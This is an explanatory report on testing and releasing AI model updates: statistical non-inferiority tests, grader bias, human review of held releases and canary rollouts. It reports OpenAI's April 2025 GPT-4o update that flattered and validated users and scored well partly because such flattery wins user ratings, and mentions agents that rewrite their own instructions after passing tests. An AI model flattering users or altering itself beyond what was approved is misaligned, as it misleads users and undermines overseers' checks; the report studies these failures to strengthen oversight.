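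Small differences between models on public leaderboards are often hard to confirm. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. In a different public comparison, *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such analyses, found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were statistically insignificant. However, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of only 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions, because the two versions disagreed on just 4% of them.

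With 150 questions and 10% disagreement, a team can therefore test for a tolerated loss of about 6.4 points, but not 2. If it can't write more questions, it can run each one several times. In an example from Miller, four answers per question halve the variance, but repeats can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose result never changes, which nearly halved one large test and kept most of the disagreements. This saves computing, but the team still has to count the dropped questions when it converts the result into points. Otherwise a loss of 2 points on the full test will look like 4 on the shortened one. If these methods aren't enough, the team should say that its test can't support a 2-point limit.

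### Lonkar's acceptance rule

A real release involves several measures and an imperfect grader. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines non-inferiority tests with other requirements into a full acceptance rule. The rule covers agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory, tools or workflows, but a company could apply it to changes its engineers write.

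The team first freezes the candidate, then must test it on questions that were not used to develop it. The team also fixes the measures, margins and grading method before seeing any results.

The candidate must then improve on the current version by a useful amount on at least one stated goal. The lower confidence bound on the gain has to exceed the minimum improvement, so a gain that is only distinguishable from zero is not enough. This is stricter than a plain non-inferiority test, which would pass a candidate that was no better than the current version.

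The new version must also pass a non-inferiority test on every protected ability, each with its own tolerated loss. The last part of this section explains why these tests use a fixed reference version for comparison.

The rule also has hard gates covering the tools the agent may use, the data it may read, its spending and any human approval the change needs. Lonkar advises against relying on a trained classifier alone for these gates when a violation would be unacceptable.

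The most unusual requirement is to calibrate the automatic grader separately for each candidate. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of grading model caused about 44% of the variance in the overall score on 141 safety test items, while rewording the grading prompt caused less than 0.5%. Across the safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, and adding questions does not fix this. Using three graders and three prompts halved the error at nine times the cost.

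When one grader marks both versions, part of its error cancels because any harshness lowers both scores, but a bias toward the candidate's style remains. If an update makes an agent's answers longer and more confident, a grader biased toward such answers will score the update higher even if the agent completes no more tasks.

Lonkar therefore has the team score a separate sample twice, once with the automatic grader and once with a trusted procedure, such as a panel of people or a program that checks the result. The difference between the two scores shows how much the grader favours the candidate. The team then subtracts a cautious estimate of that bias, along with the usual allowance for sampling error, from the candidate's measured gain.

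*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) uses a similar correction for a single failure rate. Suppose the tolerated rate is 5%, and the grader, checked against human labels on a small sample, catches 90% of real failures but also flags 10% of good answers. A system exactly at the limit would then appear to fail 14% of the time, so the team should compare the grader's figure with 14%, and lower that threshold somewhat because the 90% and 10% are estimates.

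Under Lonkar's rule, a candidate can be accepted or rejected, or its test result can be inconclusive. The current version stays in place after either a rejection or an inconclusive result, but the team records inconclusive results separately because the candidate may be fine and the test too small to show it. An accepted candidate goes through a canary rollout before it becomes permanent.

Lonkar tested the rule only in simulation, not on a real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being good (25 points better on the main goal) or bad (10 points worse). The rule required a 5-point improvement. In the harshest setting, where the grader overrated every candidate by 25 points, the rule without calibration accepted at least one bad candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably had no bad candidates, since about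 three campaigns in 3,000 would contain only good ones. With calibration, the rule accepted no bad candidate in any setting.

This outcome follows almost entirely from the chosen numbers. A bad candidate at −10 that gets a bonus of 25 scores +15, which is above the 5-point threshold. With a bonus of 10 it scores 0, and the uncalibrated rule made no errors in that case. The simulation confirms that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but it does not measure how biased real graders are.

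The rule depends heavily on those assumptions. Lonkar calibrated on data where the grader's bias was 5 points, then applied the rule where the bias was 25 points. The rule accepted bad candidates in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 observations in each sample. A team could make the same error by calibrating its grader on easy requests and testing on hard ones.

The main obstacle to using the rule as written is the amount of data it needs. With 5,000 test questions and 5,000 calibration questions for each measure, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates, even though they were 25 points better. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. To pass a candidate that is 10 points clear of a threshold, Lonkar's planning formula requires about 85,000 observations per measure, four-fifths of them for calibration. A 2-point gap would require about 2.1 million. Few companies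 could pay people to check that many answers. The bounds are deliberately cautious, and methods that account for how often the versions disagree would need far fewer observations. Most teams would do better to keep the order of the steps but use statistical methods that need less data.

### Retesting until something passes

A 5% risk of error applies to one test of one candidate. If a candidate's true loss is exactly the tolerated limit, and a team tests twenty slightly different versions with the same true loss, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team will then release that version, believing its last edit fixed the problem.

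Zhang and colleagues simulated an extreme case, testing 100 bad candidates on the same data. Releasing any that passed led to a bad release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. The candidates exceeded the tolerated loss by only a twentieth of a point, and much worse ones would pass less often, but the same calculation applies to any candidate that has some chance of passing.

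The simplest remedy is for a team to do its searching on development data and submit a single candidate to the final test. A team that wants to submit several can split the permitted error between them, or fix their order in advance and stop at the first failure. Lonkar's rule shrinks the permitted error with every attempt, so the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts the team makes. The count of attempts does not restart after a rejection or a rollback. With three measures, the first candidate gets about 0.5% for each measure's test and another 0.5% for each measure's calibration, and the tenth gets a hundredth of those amounts.

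A team can fix a rejected candidate and test it again, but the new version needs new questions and counts as another attempt. After an inconclusive result, the team can collect more evidence if it decided beforehand how much more to collect, but adding a hundred questions at a time until the candidate passes amounts to repeated retesting. The same problem arises when teams repeatedly check live data during a canary.

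### Small losses that add up

Small losses can add up when a team compares each release only with the one before it. If the team tolerates a loss of 2 points, five releases in a row can each lose 2 points and pass, leaving the system 10 points below where it started.

Medical researchers use the term "bio-creep" for a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates the cycle with a chain of four trials whose treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

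The size of the test affects how likely an AI system is to decline through a series of tolerable losses. Five losses of the full 2 points would rarely all pass a proper non-inferiority test, since each has only a 5% chance. Losses of 1 point are the more realistic danger. With 1,546 questions and 10% disagreement between versions, a candidate that is 1 point worse passes about a third of the time, and five in a row would pass less than 1% of the time. With 20,000 questions, each would pass almost every time. Careful companies with big test sets are therefore quite exposed to this kind of decline, because each loss is measured accurately and is tolerable on its own. Small teams are much more exposed if they compare bare averages instead of using a non-inferiority test, since with 1,546 questions that rule would pass five successive 1-point losses more than half the time.

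Comparing every candidate with a fixed, approved reference version, as well as with the current version, prevents the decline. In the five-release example, the first candidate is 2 points below the reference and may just pass. The second is 4 points below the reference and should fail, even though it is only 2 points below the first.

References eventually become outdated, and replacing one could restart the decline. Lonkar requires a "bridge test" in which the new reference must be non-inferior to the old one, within a stated margin. This limits the total loss to the candidate's tolerated loss plus the margins of all the bridge tests. With a tolerated loss of 2 points and two replacements at 1 point each, no accepted version should be more than 4 points below the original, apart from the small chance that one of the tests was wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, a cumulative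 budget for losses. That may suit a team that can't keep an old version running, for instance because its provider has retired the model.

Lonkar's rule compares protected abilities only with the reference, so it can miss a large loss from the current version. Suppose the reference scored 80% at citing sources and later versions raised this to 90%. With a tolerated loss of 2 points and enough questions, a candidate that scores 79% would pass, even though it scores 11 points below the version people are using. The team should also set a tolerated loss against the current version, and make a better version the reference soon after it has proved itself.

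A fixed reference also needs a stable test. If the team changes the questions or the grader, the old scores can't be compared with new ones, and the team has to run the reference again. But if the questions stay the same, engineers learn them over time and begin, deliberately or not, to write prompts that suit them. A sensible compromise is to keep the kinds of question and their proportions fixed, replace the individual questions regularly, and run both the reference and the candidate on each new set.

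## Human review of a mixed result

With enough test questions, a team can measure the size of a loss, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to test. The reviewer of a held candidate has to judge whether the measured loss matters to users, and also look for faults the tests missed. Concerns about missed faults are harder to defend in a meeting, because the reviewer may have only an impression to set against good scores.

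### OpenAI's launch decision of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to give all ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time. By OpenAI's account, the offline tests generally looked good, and the few users who had tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and some were more worried about tone and style. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

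OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, but began withdrawing it three days later and wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users. Three employees said the team had opened a channel on the company's chat system to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing.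 The two accounts could both be true if the discussion never reached the test results, but then the people deciding on the release may have heard only that something felt off, even though their colleagues had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had added as a training signal. OpenAI later said that this signal can favour agreeable answers. A flattering model would do well in both training and the test, so the test could hardly check for flattery, and the testers' impressions were the only evidence of it.

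Holding the release for a few days would probably have helped more than launching or refusing it. Someone could have asked the testers which conversations had bothered them and used those to write a rough test. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, describes people using informal checks this way, to find out what a formal test should measure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so one was feasible.

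In OpenAI's defence, outsiders don't know how often its testers had said that a model felt off when nothing was wrong. If they say it about every model, a rule that blocks a launch whenever testers are uneasy would block every launch. A company can only learn how reliable such objections are by recording them and what happened afterwards.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good, and to explicitly approving the model's behaviour for each launch. These commitments don't specify who gives that approval or how strong a qualitative signal must be to block a launch. Georgetown Law's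 *Tech Brief* (2025) asked who had authorised the April release and what threshold it had to meet, and noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

### Why people and automatic checks disagree

Maiorano's comparison of automatic checks with a language model's verdicts also shows what a human reviewer is likely to miss. Maiorano took 20 answers that the release gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, and had two people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge them without seeing the gate's verdicts. The model's verdicts compare with the gate's as follows.

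| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passed | 31 | 9 |
| Gate failed | 13 | 7 |

The two agreed on 38 of the 60 answers, or 63.3%. That sounds moderate, but two graders who mostly say yes will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The gate passed 40 of the 60 answers and the model accepted 44. Two independent graders with those pass rates would both say yes 48.9% of the time and both say no 8.9% of the time, so they would agree on 57.8% of answers by chance. The gate and the model agreed on 63.3%, which gives a kappa of (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or 0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

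Maiorano attributes the low figure to the graders checking different things. The gate failed 16 answers for slowness and four others, mostly for routing errors. The model accepted nine of the slow answers and all four of the others. The model alone rejected nine answers, including some that broke off early, invented product features, gave stock responses to specific questions or were in the wrong language.

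This explanation works well for the 13 answers that only the gate failed, but less well for the other nine, because the gate was supposed to check that a reply had substance. Some of those nine look like ordinary misses by the gate.

The human evaluators missed the same kinds of failure as the model. One of them agreed with the gate on 63.3% of answers, with a kappa of zero. These figures imply that this evaluator rejected two of the 20 answers the gate had failed and four of the 40 it had passed, or one in ten of each group. A reviewer who reads only the text of a held release will therefore tend to approve answers that failed on speed or routing, because the text looks fine.

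The two people didn't agree well with each other either. They gave the same verdict on 50 of the 60 answers, but their kappa was only 0.36, because both accepted most answers and would often have agreed by chance. By the same arithmetic, one rejected 12 answers and the other six, with only four rejections in common, so the verdicts would have depended a good deal on which of them was reviewing.

People and automatic graders can agree closely when the question is narrow. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports a blind audit of 450 answers to data-analysis questions, in which people and a language model gave the same verdict on 419, for a kappa of about 0.86. The annotators had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. Release reviewers rarely have a question this narrow, but they can get closer to one by writing down beforehand what counts as a serious failure.

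### How reviewers treat automatic verdicts

The researchers in both of those studies hid the automatic verdict from the human graders, and a release review should do the same at first. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who check a model's proposed decisions under time pressure tend to believe the model. It recommends that people set the criteria and the model apply them. Automatic graders seem to have a similar weakness. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested graders with and without details of earlier attempts and scores, and concluded that prior scores compromise the graders' independence. A team that asks a second model to assess a held candidate shouldn't include the first model's score in the request.

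Reviewers may also become less careful as they do more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

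Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload most likely explains the rise in approval rates. They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, since all four of the main agents were updated that year and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Their main evidence for habit is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but better code would produce the same pattern because it would leave less to comment on. Also, 28% of the reviewers became stricter. The study shows that approval rates drift, which is reason enough to check them against later defects, but it doesn't show whether the drift was a mistake.

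Too much material makes review harder. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what AI agents may do, participants described giving up on reading the review information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. The study suggests that tools should show important actions and unexpected behaviour first. This is a reason to keep the file for a held release short enough to read in an hour.

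### The review file

Suppose the company with the document assistant tests its new prompt on 600 questions. Correct answers rise from 82% to 87%, but the candidate leaves out the source on 54 questions, compared with 24 for the current version. The rate of missing sources has risen by 5 percentage points, and the limit was 2, so the gate holds the candidate.

"Citations down 5 points" gives the reviewer very little to work with. The individual cases are more useful. On 38 questions only the candidate left out the source, and on eight only the current version did. When somebody reads the 38, it turns out that 27 of the answers were right and 11 were wrong. Those 11 are the serious ones. If eight of them concern pay and leave, the team also has an obvious limit to propose. Its file might look like this:

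| Part of the file | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| New failures | The 38 questions with both versions' answers, the 11 wrong ones first |
| Sample of passes | 40 answers picked at random from those that passed |
| Facts missing from the text | Response time and the documents the assistant opened |
| Severity | An employee may book leave under the wrong rule; the personnel office can usually correct it |
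| Testers' objections | Their own words, with the conversations that prompted them |
| Proposed limit | The current version keeps answering questions about pay and leave |
| Expiry | After 14 days the current version takes back all questions, unless the reviewer approves an extension |
| Past exceptions | Two earlier releases with missing sources, and what happened after each |

The reviewer needs a sample of passes because the failures alone can't show what the gate missed. In Maiorano's study, the model found fault with nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed. The sample need not be evenly spread. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that human ratings are more useful when they are concentrated where automatic ratings predict them poorly. If the grader is unreliable on legal questions, for example, the reviewer should read more of those answers.

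The reviewer should read the answers and write down an opinion of them before seeing the scores. Response times and other facts can be visible from the start, since they are observations rather than judgments.

### What the reviewer may decide

The reviewer should be able to approve the candidate for everyone, reject it, approve a conditional release, or continue the hold. A reviewer who continues the hold should name the open question and who will answer it. Otherwise, the hold will last until someone ends it out of impatience. The reviewer should also be able to tighten the proposed limit, for instance by also excluding questions about contracts.

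The reviewer should not be able to waive a hard gate or raise the tolerated loss after seeing the result. If the 2-point limit on missing sources was a mistake, the team can change it for the next candidate and explain why.

The decision also needs a written reason that addresses the measure that failed. For example, saying that the answers read well does not address a failure on response time.

### How exceptions become routine

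A serious argument against any middle category is that it gives a manager who wants to launch a failing candidate an alternative to openly overruling a refusal. The manager can ask for conditions instead, and after several uneventful releases the conditions become a formality.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with popularising the term. The accident was caused by the failure of an O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets, and engineers had seen hot gas erode these seals on earlier flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why flights continued. A damaged flight was often followed by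 one with less damage or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, it began to look like normal operation. Each safe return set a precedent for the next decision, and managers and engineers could believe that they had followed every rule.

NASA had something like a conditional release. In July 1985, after an inspection indicated that a primary seal had failed on an earlier flight, the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved the final launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and that NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider them. The Commission's hearing record mentions a handwritten note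 on the problem report that read "constraint can be lifted by project manager".

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They write that under competition, the burden of proof moves to the people urging caution, as it did at NASA. They warn that staged releases repeat NASA's mistake if moving to the next stage is the default and stopping requires evidence of failure. They want each step forward to require positive evidence of safety.

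They also admit that their evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Companies that revise their safety policies may be learning rather than drifting. Another weakness of the analogy is that a company can withdraw a chatbot, but NASA could not recall a shuttle in flight. Being able to withdraw a chatbot makes any one exception less dangerous, but it probably also makes exceptions easier to grant.

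Without the middle category, teams would still feel pressure to launch. A team that can only approve or refuse a release will be tempted to loosen its limits, and loosened limits leave less of a trace than a recorded exception. Krueger and colleagues worry that teams will bypass a gate that blocks too often, and that concern applies here. It seems better to keep the category and make exceptions harder to repeat.

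### Keeping exceptions from repeating

The usual safeguards are a named owner, an expiry date, a record of past exceptions and a reviewer from outside the product team. NASA had versions of the first two before the Challenger accident, and they failed.

The problem was that Mulloy, a named owner, both imposed the constraint and lifted it. Naming one person to answer for an exception is still worthwhile, because somebody has to notice when it ends, but someone else should grant it.

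Each waiver covered a single flight, so in effect it expired after every launch, and renewing it became a habit. An expiry date therefore helps only if renewal is harder than letting the exception lapse. A second approval should require new evidence about the original failure, and preferably a different reviewer. For the document assistant, a new count of wrong answers without sources would qualify as evidence. Two weeks without complaints would not, since employees who believe a wrong answer don't complain about it.

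How much a record of exceptions can help depends on which account of NASA is right. The Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision didn't know the recent history of the seals, and that the launch would probably not have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. On that view, a log that everyone can read would solve most of the problem. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, and that what mattered was how they judged the risk. If she is right, a log would help less, because people who already think a problem is harmless will count six uneventful waivers as six successes.

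Somebody should therefore use the log to re-examine past decisions. For years before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA had accepted foam breaking off the fuel tank. After the loss, it set up a centre whose tasks included re-examining recurring problems that engineers had judged safe. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second inspection, and rotating reviewers. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether changes in companies' safety policies follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate drift. The same test would work on a log. If most of a company's exceptions fall in the week before a launch date, that suggests drift.

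Vaughan emphasises independence. NASA's safety office depended on the organisation it oversaw for money and authority, and could not run its own tests. Some of that dependence survived the reforms after Challenger. The investigators of the Columbia accident therefore asked for a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. According to Spaceflight Now's summary of their report, it would have complete control over requirements and any waivers to them.

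In an AI company, the equivalent is a reviewer who doesn't report to the person responsible for the launch date and can refuse to approve the release. The team that distrusted HH could object but evidently could not stop the launch. Barkett and colleagues also propose giving objectors a written answer and a way to appeal outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

An outsider usually knows the product less well, which is a drawback. NASA's pre-launch review was formal, adversarial and open to all, yet it approved flight after flight because its members relied on the project's analysis. The reviewer therefore needs the transcripts and the ability to run new questions, as well as a summary from the people who want to launch. A small company can't afford a separate safety office, but it can ask an engineer from another team to spend a morning reviewing the failed cases, and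 agree beforehand not to overrule that engineer's refusal.

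## Running the canary: who is exposed, how many and for how long

Once a reviewer has approved a conditional release, the team has to choose which users get the candidate, how many, and for how long. These choices determine which failures the canary can reveal. Most practical advice comes from companies that run websites and apps, and some of it needs changing for AI.

### Splitting the traffic

Canary users are usually picked at random by hashing. A formula turns each user's ID into a number that looks random, and users whose numbers fall in a certain range get the candidate. The same ID always gives the same number, so each person stays on one version. If people switched between versions, the two versions could affect each other. In Google's example, the candidate answers one request, and its answer changes the next request from the same source, which goes to the current version. This can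 easily happen in a chat, where nearly every message depends on the previous answer.

In Google's example, if a faulty version fails 20% of its requests and serves everyone, 20% of all requests fail. If it serves only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail. The smaller harm is also harder to notice, because a team that watches only the whole service will see a one-point rise that could have many causes. The team therefore has to record results for the canary and the control separately. It should also monitor absolute levels, since the two groups share equipment and a bad canary can slow the control down too.

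Google advises against evaluating a new version by switching everyone to it and comparing the results with those from before. Time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measure, so a version released on a Monday might look better or worse because people use the service differently at weekends.

The control doesn't have to include everyone outside the canary. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a method developed at Uber, with a control group the same size as the canary. Their example widens the release over five days:

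| Day | Candidate | Control | Other users, on the current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5 | 100% | none | none |

Comparing the candidate with a control group of equal size prevents misleading averages when the candidate's share of traffic changes. Suppose both versions succeed on 95% of requests on Sunday and 85% on Monday, when people ask harder questions. Total traffic is the same on both days, but the candidate gets 1% of it on Sunday and 50% on Monday. If the team compares the candidate with everyone else over the two days, the candidate's success rate is 85.2% and the other group's is 91.6%. The versions are equally good, but the candidate handled a larger proportion of its requests on the harder day.

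Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of deciding when to widen a canary rollout. A time-based schedule moves on after a fixed period unless an alarm has sounded. A power-based schedule waits until there is enough data to detect a loss of a stated size, and a risk-based schedule adjusts the pace to the estimated risk. The time-based schedule is the simplest, but it widens the rollout even when the sample was too small to reveal a problem. Evidence of quality arrives slowly for AI systems, so waiting for enough data seems much safer.

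Google recommends a very small first stage judged only by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, followed by larger stages for measures that need more data. It suggests about a dozen measures at most, because people start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms. It also strongly advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Each measure should cover a period no longer than the canary. If a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors over the past hour, it will count errors that happened before the canary started.

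The candidate also has to stay the same throughout the canary. Lonkar warns that an agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory is no longer the version that passed the offline tests.

### How many requests it takes

The number of requests in a canary matters more than the percentage. Suppose a failure strikes one request in 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

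At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a canary needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the service handles 100,000 requests a day, a 5% canary handles 5,000 of them and needs six days. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of requests needed. If a canary handles n requests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

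Commey suggests giving a new prompt 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. On this service, that means 5,000 to 20,000 requests. A sample of 5,000 is enough to catch a failure that affects one request in 1,700, and 20,000 is enough for one in 6,700. On an internal assistant that gets 2,000 questions a day, the same rule gives only 100 to 400, and 100 answers without a failure can't rule out a 3% failure rate. Small services need a larger share of users or a longer canary.

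Seeing a failure once doesn't show that the candidate caused it, because the current version may fail in the same way. If the current version fails once in 10,000 requests and the candidate twice, it takes about 235,000 requests in each group to detect the difference reliably, or 47 days if each group gets 5,000 a day. When a rare failure is serious, somebody should read the case and look for the cause without waiting for enough data to compare the failure rates.

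Detecting a general fall in quality is a different problem. Suppose the current version succeeds on 90% of requests and the team wants to notice if the candidate succeeds on only 88%. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02²

or about 3,800 graded requests. In the earlier offline example, about 1,500 questions were enough to test for a loss of the same size, mainly because both versions answered the same questions. In a canary, the two groups of users ask different things, and that adds noise.

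With only 400 requests in each group, the team would miss such a fall about 85% of the time.

These calculations assume that each request is independent, but one person's requests tend to succeed or fail together. If each user sends ten requests and the results for the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the team needs 2.8 times as many requests, or about 10,600 in each group. Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring this correlation in Uber's data produced too many false alarms.

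The calculations also assume that the team tests the data once. In practice, people keep checking. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this with tests meant for a single use. If a team runs a standard 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Sequential tests, which both Netflix and Uber adopted, keep that chance at the chosen level even with constant checking. They usually need more data to detect a small loss, but they can let a team stop a very bad release within minutes.

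A team that releases daily can't run a six-day canary for each version unless the canaries overlap. It can instead release less often, or run shorter canaries that catch only common failures and rely on other tests for the rare ones. Google warns against running a canary only at quiet times, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. For a service that people use differently at weekends, a full week seems a sensible minimum.

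### What is different about AI

Error codes don't reveal an AI system's wrong answers, and users often don't object to them. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures and an overt sign in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

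The 79% probably overstates the problem for longer conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so could not complain in a later one. Among conversations with several messages, 50% of failures were invisible. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, they found far fewer failures. Most were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because all of these conversations had only one user message.

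Complaints are a poor way to monitor a canary. If only 12% of failures lead to a complaint, a team that relies on complaints needs about 250,000 requests to catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, which takes 50 days on the 5% canary.

The alternative is to grade a random sample of answers from both groups, without telling the graders which version wrote them. At two minutes an answer, grading 3,800 from each group takes a person about 250 hours. Automatic graders are much faster, but their errors make a difference between versions harder to detect. If a grader catches 90% of bad answers and flags 10% of good ones, a real fall of 2 points is measured as 1.6 points, with more noise, and detecting it takes about 9,400 answers from each group.

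User ratings arrive slowly. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OpenHands, a coding agent, with 15,000 users. Only about 5% of sessions got a rating, so it took two to three weeks to collect at least 150 ratings for each version. In one comparison, the estimated difference in satisfaction based on ratings alone was between −4% and +12%. Training a model to predict the missing ratings, and correcting its errors against the real ones, narrowed this range to between 2% and 8%. Three language models that read the full sessions predicted the ratings less accurately than this simple model. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven offline coding benchmarks, but live users rated it about 8% lower.

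Conversations and agent tasks can be long, and many failures appear late. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark of AI sales agents, automatic checks found that 5% of unsafe runs first went wrong in the first turn and 73% in the third or fourth. The timing presumably depends on how the benchmark sets up its conversations, but a team that graded only first replies would miss many failures. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If an agent takes two days to complete a task, a 24-hour canary would end before any task was finished.

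People also change what they ask in response to the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 100 users of each version ask for help with a routine email. Both versions write a usable email 90% of the time, but the candidate's is more often excellent, and users who get an excellent one come back with a harder request. The candidate succeeds on 70% of hard requests and the current version on only 30%. Yet over two rounds the candidate's average success rate is 81% and the current version's is 87%, because the candidate has received far more hard requests.

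A team that watched only the average would withdraw the better version. A worse candidate can also score well because it steers people towards easy requests. Li suggests reporting the mix of requests alongside the success rate for each type. The team can also replay the same requests through both versions, which removes the effect of users' choices but hides any real change in how people use the product.

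Averages can hide damage even when the mix stays the same. At Netflix, a change might leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making the longest waits longer, and people with slow connections are already the most likely to leave. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of waiting times. For an AI system, it helps to break quality down by subject, language, conversation length and the machine that produced the answer.

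### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse for some users. Anthropic's usual tests and small canary groups did not stop the faults from reaching users.

The routing error began on 5 August. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs, and users got worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Keeping people on one version makes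 a canary easier to interpret, but here it concentrated the harm on a smaller group.

The output corruption began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai characters, or code might contain obvious syntax errors. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back.

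The compiler fault surfaced in new code for choosing each next word, deployed at about the same time. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks from the most likely. To save time, the servers found the most likely ones with an approximate method, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. Engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause, so they removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been masking the bug. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

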